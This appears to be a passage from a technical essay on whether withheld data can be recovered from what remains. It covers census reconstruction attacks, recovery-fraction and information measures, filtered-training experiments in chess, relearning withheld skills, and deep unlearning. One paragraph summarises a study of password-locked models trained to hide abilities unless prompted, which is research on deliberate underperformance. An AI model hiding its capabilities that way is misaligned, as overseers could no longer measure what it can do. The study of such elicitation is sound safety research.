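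The small blocks are more informative. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guessing got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20% of records on all four characteristics. Ruggles and Van Riper took the almost 80% that didn't match as a sign of failure, but their own explanation suggests otherwise. The key block tables give ages mostly in five-year groups, so a year picked at random within the right group will be correct about one time in five. On this account, nearly all the errors are in age, and only by a few years. The two also write that someone can easily rearrange one set of tables into individual records with "near-perfect accuracy" apart from exact age. Despite their language, the two sides therefore agree that the published tables contained most of the individual records, to within an age group, though they still dispute whether this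 harms anyone.

Ruggles and Van Riper also argued that an intruder "would have no means of determining if any particular inference was true." In a reply to a critic, Ruggles added that a private investigator would give up after finding that most of the data were wrong. Their argument was a fair reading of what the Bureau had published by 2021, but it no longer holds for blocks with zero solution variability, because an investigator can check which blocks those are.

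### Guessing from the neighbours

Many American blocks are racially homogeneous. If 95 of a block's 100 residents are White, anyone who guesses that a given resident is White will usually be right, without reconstructing anything. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made guesses of this kind using 2010 census data and called the method a "non-attack", because it only draws the statistical inferences that a census exists to support. If this method does about as well as the Bureau's attack, the attack's success rate is not evidence of a breach.

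This objection applies to the Bureau's early totals. The Bureau confirmed 180 million of 238 million putative re-identifications, an accuracy of about 76%. Ruggles and Van Riper found that guessing the most common race and ethnicity in a person's block is right for 77.8% of people. The two figures cover slightly different populations, but they give no reason to think that the attack beats guessing for the average person.

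Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing from the neighbours may be legitimate statistics. To separate this from a breach, they ask what someone could infer about a person if that person's own record had been left out of the census. Their example is a block of 20 men, 12 of them non-Hispanic White. Nineteen are aged 20, and the only 21-year-old is also the only Hispanic White man. Someone who always guesses the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity gets his wrong whether or not his record is included. Someone who guesses in proportion to the block's make-up has a 1 in 20 chance of being right if his record is included, and no chance if it isn't. Someone who reconstructs the records and knows his age can identify his race and ethnicity with certainty, but only if his record is included. Abowd and colleagues count this last inference as a breach because it depends entirely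 on his census response.

Ideally, the researchers would have removed each person in turn, repeated the swapping, rebuilt the tables and run the attack again. This was impractical for a whole country, so they used the two kinds of guesser as baselines and concentrated on people unlike their neighbours, such as the 3.4 million in the previous figures. Guessing the most common combination is by definition wrong for all of them, while the attack was right for 95%. If their records had been missing, the attack would have had nothing to match them to, since nobody else in the block shared their sex and age group. The homogeneous-block argument therefore doesn't apply to these people, but it still applies to the 58% figure, most of which probably consists of people whom a guess would have got right anyway.

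### No known victim

Nobody is known to have used the method against a real person. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, states that there is "not a single documented case" of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from decennial census data. Ruggles and Van Riper add that an attacker would have little reason to use the method, because the census asks only about basic characteristics, many of which are available from voter registration or property records.

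Abowd and colleagues respond that malicious users don't advertise what they do. They also describe users who would benefit without any malice, such as redistricting experts and local demographers, who keep databases of names and addresses and routinely improve them with census tables. Some census answers are hard to get elsewhere. For example, commercial databases often lack the race and ethnicity of children, for legal reasons. Other tables from the 2010 census cover household relationships, which could expose a same-sex couple or a flat with more tenants than its lease allows. The researchers did not reconstruct households, but they explain how to add the relevant tables to the equations.

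The lack of known re-identifications is weak evidence of safety, because a successful one would leave no trace in the Bureau's systems and the victim would probably never hear of it. It does suggest that demand for such data has been low, at least among people whose attacks would be detected. The law forbids publications that make people identifiable, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The attack also does not require access to the Bureau. Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures* describes outside researchers who reconstructed census records from published statistics by a different method.

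### More swapping, or blank cells

For the 2020 census the Bureau chose a method based on differential privacy, which adds noise to the counts themselves. Abowd and colleagues report that it defended against this attack at the settings the Bureau used, though they acknowledge that undiscovered attacks might still work. They ran the same tests on two alternatives that would have avoided such noise. One was swapping more households, and the other was the suppression rules of the 1980 census, under which the Bureau left certain table cells blank.

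Neither swapping nor suppression stopped the attack. Swapping leaves every unswapped household exposed, and a reader can often work out a suppressed cell from the totals around it. The paper concludes that the available alternatives either fail to protect people or damage the data too much for redistricting, which is the main legal use of the block tables. States need to know the racial make-up of small areas to comply with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Swapped households have the same numbers of people and adults, so swapping preserves a block's total and voting-age populations. But it can change the block's racial make-up, and more swapping changes it more. Stricter suppression removes the figures altogether. If the Bureau had applied its 2010 rules for individual records to its tables, it would have had to withhold most block-level data, even with much lower population thresholds.

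Such results are hard to interpret without a baseline. An earlier test of heavy swapping, for example, produced match rates that fit two opposing conclusions. Ruggles and Van Riper report that the Bureau altered the sizes and locations of many households and then swapped half of all households, yet the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. The Bureau concluded that even extreme swapping does not protect people. The critics concluded that most of the matches had been due to chance, and that swapping every household would have produced a similar rate.

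In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to any of its statistics. The order makes coarsening, such as rounding or wider age ranges, the preferred protection and permits suppression as a last resort. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that this moves the Bureau closer to its 1980 standards, which the Bureau had found insufficient in its own simulated attacks. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reports that the Bureau may publish less data for redistricting as a result. That would be consistent with the tests. The attack worked even though the 2010 tables already grouped most adult ages, so coarsening that stopped it would probably have to remove much of the detail about individual blocks.

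### Choosing the baseline

A recovery rate means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing, and an average can hide the people for whom guessing fails. If nine of a block's ten residents are White and one is Asian, guessing "White" for everyone is right 90% of the time but wrong for the Asian resident. A perfect reconstruction would get that resident right too, yet its average accuracy over the block would be only ten percentage points higher.

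The baseline also has to use the same scoring rule as the attack, which the 52.6% figure did not, and it should not benefit from the protected information. The same precautions apply to a language model trained on filtered data. If it answers 40% of four-option questions on a withheld subject correctly, random guessing accounts for 25 of those percentage points. If the wrong options are easy to spot, a model that knows nothing about the subject might also reach 40%.

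## Measuring what the rest of a corpus teaches

A filtered model that scores 40% on four-option questions about the withheld subject beats random guessing by 15 percentage points. Those 15 points could be nearly everything the withheld documents would have taught, or only a small part. To find out which, an experimenter trains a second model in the same way on the whole corpus and gives both models the same test.

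### Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models

If the unfiltered model scores 60%, it gains 35 percentage points over guessing, while the filtered model gains 15. The recovery fraction is the filtered model's gain over the baseline divided by the unfiltered model's gain:

(40 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 15/35 ≈ 0.43

A fraction of 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing, and a fraction of 1 means filtering did not change the score. As with the census match rates, the result depends on the baseline. If someone who knew nothing about the subject could score 35% by ruling out silly options, the recovery fraction would be only 5/25, or 0.2.

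Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, made this comparison for grammar and for facts, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, they removed every sentence in which a parser found a given construction, and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. In one test, on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation nearby, the unfiltered model assigned the higher probability to the correct sentence 86% of the time and the filtered model 54%. Guessing gives 50%, so the recovery fraction was 0.11.

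For facts, researchers removed sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one half, unless that name was very common. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Random guessing would score about 0.1%, so the recovery fraction was 0.80. More individual answers changed than these averages show. Of the 601 facts in the test, the unfiltered model got about 113 right. The filtered model got 52 of these wrong but got about 30 others right. One reason for the new correct answers is that removing Warsaw also removed a likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals, so the filtered model could correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic.

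It is unclear how the filtered model learned the facts it kept. Some sentences probably got past the filter because they used names it did not recognise. The model probably also learned from indirect evidence. When Sindlinger and colleagues estimated which sentences had most influenced a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences named only one half of the fact, and 19% named both halves.

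Two training runs can also differ by chance, and this study had only one run of each kind. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines a comparison that averages out this variation. The experimenter trains many models on random subsets of the corpus and then, for any document, compares the models trained on it with those that were not. A small difference can mean that the rest of the corpus already teaches what the document contains, or that none of the models learned it. The recovery fraction distinguishes these cases, but it becomes unstable when the unfiltered model scores only slightly above the baseline. On one grammar test, about word order in questions, the unfiltered model scored 58.7% and the filtered model 44.5%. This gives a recovery fraction of −0.63, which mostly reflects the small denominator.

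### Better guesses and remaining uncertainty

The recovery fraction is a poor measure for a secret with many possible values. Suppose a password is one of a million equally likely strings, and the retained data narrow it to a thousand. If the unfiltered model has memorised the password, the recovery fraction is only about 0.001, even though an attacker who can try a thousand passwords will now succeed.

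*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that handles this case better. The measure divides the probability of a correct guess with the data by the probability without them, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the result. The guess without the data is the best one someone could make beforehand, such as the most common race in a census block. The password becomes a thousand times easier to guess, a gain of about 10 bits. In the four-option test, the filtered model's gain is log₂(40/25), or 0.68 bits, and the unfiltered model's is 1.26 bits.

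Stadler and colleagues also define the gain for someone who already has side information. In the example of the directors' meeting, suppose that a quarter of all meetings take place in Lyon, that the train ticket raises the probability of Lyon to 60%, and that the ticket and the hotel bill together raise it to 80%. Someone who starts with neither document gains 1.68 bits from the two together. For someone who already has the ticket, the bill adds only 0.42 bits. A developer who tests a filter without considering side information may therefore overestimate how much the retained data adds, or underestimate it if the side information is what makes a document useful.

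A developer may not know what an attacker will try to guess about the protected data. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) therefore measures the most that seeing the released data can improve the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, whatever the target. If this maximal leakage is ℓ bits, no guess becomes more than 2^ℓ times as likely to be right. Calculating it requires the probabilities that connect the protected data to the released data, which nobody has for a large corpus of text.

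Entropy measures uncertainty, also in bits. If the meeting is equally likely to be in any of four cities, the entropy is 2 bits. If the documents make Lyon 80% likely and the other three cities share the remaining 20% equally, the entropy falls by 0.96 bits to about 1.04. Conditional entropy is the remaining uncertainty averaged over everything the documents might have contained, and mutual information is the average reduction.

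A large reduction in uncertainty does not always make a secret easy to guess. Issa and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Smith, illustrated here with an 80-bit key. One system reveals the whole key an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise. Another always reveals the first 11 bits. The all-or-nothing system reveals about 10.2 bits on average, slightly less than the other system. But it lets an attacker guess the key at least one time in eight, while the chance of guessing it under the other system is 2⁻⁶⁹. A filter that occasionally misses a complete copy of a document resembles the all-or-nothing system, so an average over many documents can make the filter look safer than it is.

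### Information that a model can use

Conditional entropy assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Such a reader could decrypt the messages and read the opponent's plans, so the messages contain a great deal of information about the plans, but someone who cannot break the encryption learns almost nothing from them.

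Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of predictors, V, such as all the models that a person can afford to run. Let Y be the unknown and X the evidence. For each predictor, they take the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer. The lowest average that any member of V can achieve is the remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y|X). Usable information is the improvement that the evidence makes possible:

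I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor gets no evidence. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

In classical information theory, processing data can never increase the information they contain about something else. Processing can increase usable information, however, as when decrypting a message lets a weak predictor use it. Similarly, the retained data may completely determine a withheld fact that a small model cannot infer from them, while a larger model may infer it. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging V, the set of allowed predictors, never increases the remaining uncertainty. A test of one model therefore cannot set an upper limit on what a stronger model would recover.

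The problem also arises within a single model. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network's internal numbers may encode a fact in a form too complicated for a simple predictor to use well. An experimenter who relies on such a predictor could wrongly conclude that the fact is absent.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) extends this line of work from answering a question to learning from data in general. It divides the information in data into structure that a learner with limited computing power can learn and content that looks random to that learner. Epiplexity is the amount of structure, estimated roughly from how far a model's prediction error falls during training. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules and its own practice games.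 Because the rules fit into a short program, classical measures assign almost no information to what AlphaZero learned. For the same reason, they assign almost none to a theorem that a mathematician derives from axioms. But epiplexity does not show whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so a developer could not use it to check whether a corpus still teaches one withheld skill.

### Why a low score does not show absence

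A model may fail a test because the experimenter asked in the wrong way. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied this by training models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the abilities without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Rewarding good answers often worked too, though less reliably. The researchers hid these abilities on purpose, and abilities hidden by accident may behave differently.

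Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. If a filtered model passes a test after seeing a hundred examples, it may have already known the subject or learned it from the examples. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know how many examples a model with no relevant knowledge would have required. Marosi and Antal built their November 2026 study around this comparison.

### Removing the examples of one skill

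Marosi and Antal used a method they call target thinning. The model reads every token in the corpus, but at the positions that exercise a chosen skill, training corrects only a fraction f of its predictions. At f = 0, the model gets none of the skill's training targets. In chess, the skill was replying to check, which came up at about 7% of positions. They also studied the board game Othello, molecules written as strings of characters, nested brackets and ordinary web text. Their largest models had 7 billion parameters.

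A model that is better overall will usually do better at any particular skill, so the experimenters needed to compare models that had made equal progress on everything else. They measured this progress by background loss, the model's average prediction error, in nats, on held-out text outside the thinned targets. For chess, they defined competence as the probability the model gives to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gives to legal replies and to moves that leave the king under attack.

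Thinning delayed the skill, meaning that a model needed a lower background loss to reach the same competence. Keeping a tenth of the in-check targets delayed it by 0.29 to 0.49 nats in models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, with almost no trend across model sizes. Removing random targets at the same density caused no delay. Discarding whole games that contained a check caused 78–87% as much delay as thinning to the same share, so the results probably also apply to document filters. Marosi and Antal used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the delays of six skills in 7-billion-parameter models, with an average error of 0.058 nats.

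### Corpus support

The study's central formula uses odds, the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of one that leaves the king under attack. A competence of 90% corresponds to odds of 9. Suppose that, at the same background loss, a model trained with none of the in-check targets has odds of 1 and a model trained with all of them has odds of 9. The skill's own examples then add 8 to the odds. Corpus support, written τ, is the contribution from the rest of the corpus divided by the contribution from the skill's own examples, so here τ is 1/8.

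To predict what happens when training keeps only some of the targets, Marosi and Antal assume that the model averages over all the training targets that look alike to it. The targets for the skill are moves that players actually made, so none of them leaves the king under attack. All the probability on such moves must come from the rest of the corpus. Under these assumptions, the odds rise in a straight line as f goes from 0 to 1:

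odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Dividing by odds(1) and substituting τ gives the effective supervision, which is the fraction of the fully trained model's odds that remains:

odds(f) / odds(1) = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

If the fully trained odds are 9 and none of the targets are kept (f = 0), a corpus support of τ = 0.15 gives odds of 9 × 0.15/1.15, or about 1.17, which is a competence of 54%. A corpus support of 0.015 gives odds of about 0.13, or a competence of 12%. Keeping a tenth of the targets raises competence to about 66% and 50% respectively, so a few surviving examples make a large difference when τ is small.

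These two values of τ are close to what Marosi and Antal measured in chess. Corpus support was 0.15–0.16 at a background loss of 2.8 nats and fell to 0.014–0.015 at 1.85 nats. However, the worked example holds the fully trained odds at 9, while in the experiment they rose fivefold over this range. The odds of the model with no in-check targets rose by only half, so it got better at the skill but fell further behind the fully trained model.

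The formula describes a single position. Scores pooled over many positions shift by less, because changing the odds at a position where the model is almost certain hardly changes the total. Marosi and Antal measure shifts in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a shift of one logit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. In chess, the pooled score moved by only 0.55 to 0.67 logits for each logit of shift at individual positions. If the pooled odds of the fully trained model were 9, the two competences in the example would be roughly 73% and 42% instead of 54% and 12%.

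### Where the formula works

At f = 0 the formula restates how Marosi and Antal measure τ, so the real test is how well it predicts models that kept some of the targets, using only a model that kept all of them and a model that kept none. For chess models with 9.7 million parameters, the typical error was 0.039 logits, or about 4% in the odds. For larger chess models, including one that kept only 1% of the targets, it was 0.089 logits. Leaving out corpus support raised these errors to 0.92 and 1.59 logits, so accurate predictions require including what the rest of the corpus contributes.

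The formula also worked for the capitals of countries in 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text. Its error was 0.14 logits, less than the 0.31-logit difference between two training runs with different random starts. This test covered only one retained fraction, 30%.

The formula worked much less well for most other skills. The table gives the typical errors for models with 9.7 million parameters, before and after the researchers adjusted the formula to fit each skill.

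| Skill | Error with no fitting (logits) | Error after fitting (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: replying to check | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Web text: subject–verb agreement | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Othello: forced move | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Molecules: closing a branch | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Othello: forced pass | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Molecules: closing a ring | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Nested brackets: closing a bracket | 1.71 | 0.39 |

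An error of 1.71 logits puts the predicted odds off by a factor of more than five. The formula underestimated the loss from thinning where a model without the targets had no competence. Even in chess, giving each position its own τ made the predictions worse than using a single value, although the derivation starts from individual positions. The formula is therefore probably better as a summary of how skills respond to thinning than as a literal account of what happens in the network. A developer could not apply it to a new skill without testing it first.

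### Chess without any checks

Target thinning leaves the moves that answer a check in the model's input, so the model might learn from them. To rule this out, Marosi and Antal trained four chess models, with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters, only on games without a check. They then gave each model the moves of held-out games up to the first check.

The models put only about half of their probability on legal replies, against 85–91% for fully trained models. Among the legal replies, however, the move they rated most probable was the one actually played in 65–68% of games. The figure for fully trained models was 68–71%, and always choosing the most common legal move would give about 40%. Measured from that 40% baseline, the recovery fraction is about 0.9.

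A model could achieve some of this by learning which moves are usually good, without understanding check. To test for this, the researchers found pairs of positions in which the same piece can make the same two quiet moves. In each position only one of the moves deals with the check, and it is a different move in each, so a model that ignores the board cannot get both right. The smallest model preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for fully trained models. This gives a recovery fraction of about 0.7 to 0.8. The same models have quite different recovery fractions under different definitions of the skill.

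Kings matter even in games without a check. Players avoid moves that would expose their own king, and a model can learn from this which squares are dangerous. In a separate experiment with thinned targets, removing the targets at such positions reduced corpus support by 63%, while removing random groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%. To make a filter more thorough, a developer would therefore have to find and remove related material that contains no example of the withheld skill.

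The models' learning was also patchy. Marosi and Antal took the smallest model trained without checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. The probability it gave to legal replies rose from 57% to 90% in new knight-check positions, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Each of these training experiments was run only once.

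### Learning the withheld skill later

A developer who withholds data also needs to know how easily someone could teach the model the skill afterwards. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained models on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on Python code. They measured the head start from the earlier training as the extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. For a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the head start was about 1,000 times the size of the fine-tuning data. Larger models had a larger head start. Adding other programming languages to the earlier training increased the head start about tenfold when the model had seen almost no Python.

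Marosi and Antal applied the same idea to withheld skills. They took chess models trained without the in-check targets, put the targets back, and counted the tokens the models needed to give legal replies 60% of the probability. Starting from the most advanced point of each training run, the models needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model of the same size needed. These figures exclude some preparatory training that contained none of the returned targets, and including it raises them to 3.1–7.5%.

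A trained model might learn any new rule quickly, so a fast recovery does not by itself show that the model had already learned part of this skill. The researchers therefore created a control rule by shuffling the names of the moves, so that each correct reply to check was consistently replaced by a different move. Models starting from scratch needed almost the same amount of data to learn either rule. Models that had already learned to play chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the shuffled rule as for the real one.

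One of the 9.7-million-parameter models learned the real rule with about 0.8% of the data needed from scratch, and the shuffled rule with about 10%. General progress had therefore cut the data needed for even an arbitrary rule about tenfold. The further 13-fold reduction for the real rule is good evidence that the model had learned something from the corpus that was specific to the withheld skill.

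### A wider gap that is easier to close

As the chess models trained without in-check targets improved at everything else, they fell further behind fully trained models at the withheld skill. As background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, the gap grew by 1.39 logits, a factor of four in the odds. But the models also needed less data to learn the skill as their background loss fell.

Both trends probably have the same cause. A model that already represents the board well learns more from each example of a reply to check. The fully trained model learns from these examples throughout, so it pulls ahead. The other model learns nothing from them until the targets return, and then learns quickly because it too already represents the board well. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford also found a gap that widened with model size when they filtered medical text.

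Marosi and Antal use the performance of a fully trained model to predict how much data a model at the same background loss needs to learn a withheld skill. When the fully trained model had only just reached the required level, a chess model without the targets needed about 30% of the data required from scratch. For each logit by which the fully trained model exceeded that level, the amount of data needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold for molecules. The pattern did not hold for Othello, because the models learned the withheld rule within a few training steps almost regardless of their earlier progress.

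The filtered model's own score on the withheld skill was a much worse guide to how much data it would need to learn it. Among 207 cases in which models scored close to the minimum, the researchers tried to predict which of two models would learn the skill with less data. The fully trained model's performance gave the right order for 85% of pairs, while the filtered model's own score did so for 53%, which is close to chance. For example, a molecule model trained without the digits that close rings gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004, which looks like complete ignorance. Two training steps after the digits were restored as training targets, the probability was 0.36. Those two steps contained thousands of examples, so the model had not simply had the skill all along, but its earlier score did not indicate how soon it would learn.

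The results at 7 billion parameters were similar but less complete. Two models trained without the targets for capital cities reached the required level from the last point in training with 1.8% and 1.1% of the data needed when training from scratch. Neither model reached it within the time allowed from any of the three earliest points. When the researchers replaced each capital with another country's, the model needed 12 times as much data as for the true capitals.

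They also filtered out 97% of the text about the programming language Rust. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. After they restored the Rust text, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy, and nine tenths of it with 13%. These percentages understate how much Rust the filtered model had seen, because they exclude the Rust text that the filter missed. Counting that text, the model needed 28% as much Rust text as the unfiltered model to close half of the gap, and 18% as much to close nine tenths.

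Each of these 7-billion-parameter models trained on fewer than 4 billion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use for models of that size. The share of data needed to close half of the gap also did not fall steadily in every experiment. It had no clear trend with size in smaller models trained without astronomy, Rust or Chinese.

Filtered models were still harder to retrain than models that had the skill removed after training. Chess models that never trained on the in-check targets needed 5 to 20 times as much data to reach the required level as models that learned the skill and then lost it through unlearning or further training without the targets. Much of this advantage depends on thorough filtering. When 3% of the in-check targets were left in the training data, models needed only a quarter as much retraining to learn the skill as when none were.

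## Facts that follow from other facts

A model can reconstruct a withheld fact in a single step if other facts in the retained data imply it, whereas a chess model learns part of a withheld skill gradually, from many games. The simplest case is a table whose entries must add up to published totals, so that a missing entry can be calculated from the others.

### Why one blank cell is not enough

Suppose a health office counts the patients with two illnesses in two towns:

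| | Illness A | Illness B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North town | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| South town | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | 52 |

The office decides that the 7 is too sensitive to publish and leaves that cell blank. Anyone can restore it by subtracting 10 from 17. If the office also hides the 10, the column for illness B still gives 22 − 15 = 7. To protect the 7, the office has to hide all four inner cells, although only one is sensitive. Statisticians call hiding the extra cells complementary suppression.

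Let x be the missing count. The totals then determine the other three cells: 17 − x beside it, 22 − x above it, and 13 + x in the opposite corner. No count can be negative, so x can be any whole number from 0 to 17. In a larger table, the office uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest values the hidden cell could have. If that range is too narrow, the office hides more cells.

Choosing the blanks by eye is risky because a reader may still be able to work out a hidden cell by combining several rows and columns. Cox (2009), in *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack*, gives a table in which every row and column with a blank has at least two, so subtracting the visible cells from a single total never reveals a hidden value. But the hidden cells in two of the rows add up to 19, and the hidden cells in two of the columns add up to 18. The two rows contain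 the same hidden cells as the two columns plus one more, so that extra cell must be 1.

Side information narrows the range further. In an example from *Solving the Cell Suppression Problem on Tabular Data with Linear Constraints* (Fischetti and Salazar, 2001), the totals show only that one hidden investment figure is between 5 and 30 million guilders. An attacker who already knew each hidden figure to within 50% could narrow this to between 18 and 26 million. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses suppression for its figures on jobs and wages. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) reports this and objects that the method protects only against "linear attackers", who add, subtract and multiply by constants. Someone who knew what an industry usually pays could estimate a hidden payroll from a published headcount, and the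 linear program would not account for that.

### The set of derivable facts

Totals are one kind of rule connecting pieces of information, and other rules connect ordinary facts. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) write each fact as two things and a relation, such as (Camila, child, Wyatt), meaning that Camila's child is Wyatt. A knowledge base K is a set of such facts, and a rule set R contains statements of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The derivable set, Ω(K, R), is everything obtained by starting with K, applying every rule, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears.

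Suppose someone wants to remove a target fact k and deletes a set of facts U from K. The unlearning is deep if k is not in Ω(K ∖ U, R), the set of facts that can be derived from the remaining facts using the rules R. It is superficial if k has been deleted but can still be derived. Wu and colleagues wrote the definition for trained models, but it also works for redaction if K is the set of facts stated in the corpus and U is the set that the filter removes.

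In their example, the target is that Camila's child is Wyatt. Suppose the knowledge base also contains four related facts:

- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Xavier's wife is Camila.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Xavier's child is Wyatt.

If the only rule is that anyone whose father is a woman's husband is her child, the target "Camila's child is Wyatt" follows from "Camila's husband is Xavier" and "Wyatt's father is Xavier". It is then enough to delete the target and either of those facts. If we add the rule that a man's wife has him as her husband, "Xavier's wife is Camila" restores "Camila's husband is Xavier", so removing the marriage means deleting both statements of it. Deleting "Wyatt's father is Xavier" still works until we also add the rule that a man's child has him as a father. With all three rules, we have to delete two supporting facts instead of one, either both statements about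 the marriage or both about Xavier and Wyatt.

A deletion set is minimal if putting back any part of it makes the target derivable again. There can be several minimal sets because removing any one premise breaks a deduction, and the sets can differ in size. With the first two rules, one minimal set contains the target and the fact about the father, while another contains the target and both statements of the marriage. The better choice depends on what else the facts are used for, since losing the marriage might matter more to a genealogist and losing the father more to a school.

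Finding the smallest set of facts to delete is hard because the choices interact. The set must include at least one premise from every way of deriving the target. Computer scientists call this the hitting set problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. *Total Protection of Analytic Invariant Information in Cross Tabulated Tables* uses the same problem to prove that finding the best set of table cells to blank out can be just as hard, even though checking a proposed set is fast. Wu and colleagues therefore generated deletion sets at random and trimmed each one until it was minimal. For more than half of the facts in their test data, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

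### Four unlearning methods in 2024

To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four language models on these facts and tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

The researchers used four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective on the target, making the model less likely to produce it. Negative preference optimisation does something similar but limits how far the model drifts from its original state. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to memorise the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. The last method, Who's Harry Potter, uses such a copy to find the words that memorising made more likely, then lowers their probability in the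 original model's answers.

The researchers gave each result two scores. Recall is the share of a minimal deletion set that the method removed, measured against whichever minimal set it came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knew. The table shows average accuracy once recall reached at least 80%.

| Model | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimisation | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
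|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama2-7b (7 billion) | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama3-8b (8 billion) | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

No combination kept 80% of the other facts, even though each run had to remove only one target. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, so the damage came from removing the supporting facts as well. Most of it was to facts close to the target. At the same level of recall, gradient ascent left the two Llama models with over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

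These losses occur because the methods are too imprecise to remove one fact without disturbing related ones. They don't include the facts that deep unlearning has to remove, because the accuracy score leaves out the deletion set. A corpus filter that removed exactly a minimal deletion set would score 100% on both measures. The difficulty would be identifying that set and finding every sentence that states one of its facts.

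### Supporting facts in real models

An advantage of invented families is that the experimenters know every rule. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used real facts, for which nobody has a complete list of rules. For example, a model may no longer output that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still retain the facts that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

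The researchers chose 200 target facts for each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts, collected those it retained with some confidence, and followed connections between facts up to three steps long. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how well these facts supported the target. On 50 test cases, its ratings agreed closely with those of PhD students. Counting the supporting facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases, and by more than 30% in over half. Facts retained with low confidence also contributed to this drop.

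Some inferences were weaker than deductions. One model had lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It retained the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building. The judge inferred the missing fact from these, but a company can own a building that a different architect designed. The study therefore measures how well someone could guess a removed fact, and a higher rating does not mean that the fact follows logically.

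*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models with questions in six logical forms. The score is the percentage fall in the model's accuracy, so 100 means it no longer answers any question correctly. Scores depended heavily on the form of the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, the task vector method scored 63.5 on chains ("A leads to B, and B leads to C") but only 27.6 on questions that require reasoning backwards ("A would imply B, but B is false, so A is false"). On Qwen3-14B, a newer method called PALU scored 80.4 on direct questions and −0.9 on backward ones, which means the model answered those slightly better than before.

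These questions use the removed fact as an unstated step towards a different answer. For example, after unlearning has targeted the fact that a man was a French citizen, one question asks on which continent he held citizenship. A correct answer suggests that the model still has the fact but fails to state it when asked directly. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that unlearning hides facts than that models reconstruct them from other facts. A model that never saw the fact might do worse on the same questions.

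### Cutting the supporting paths

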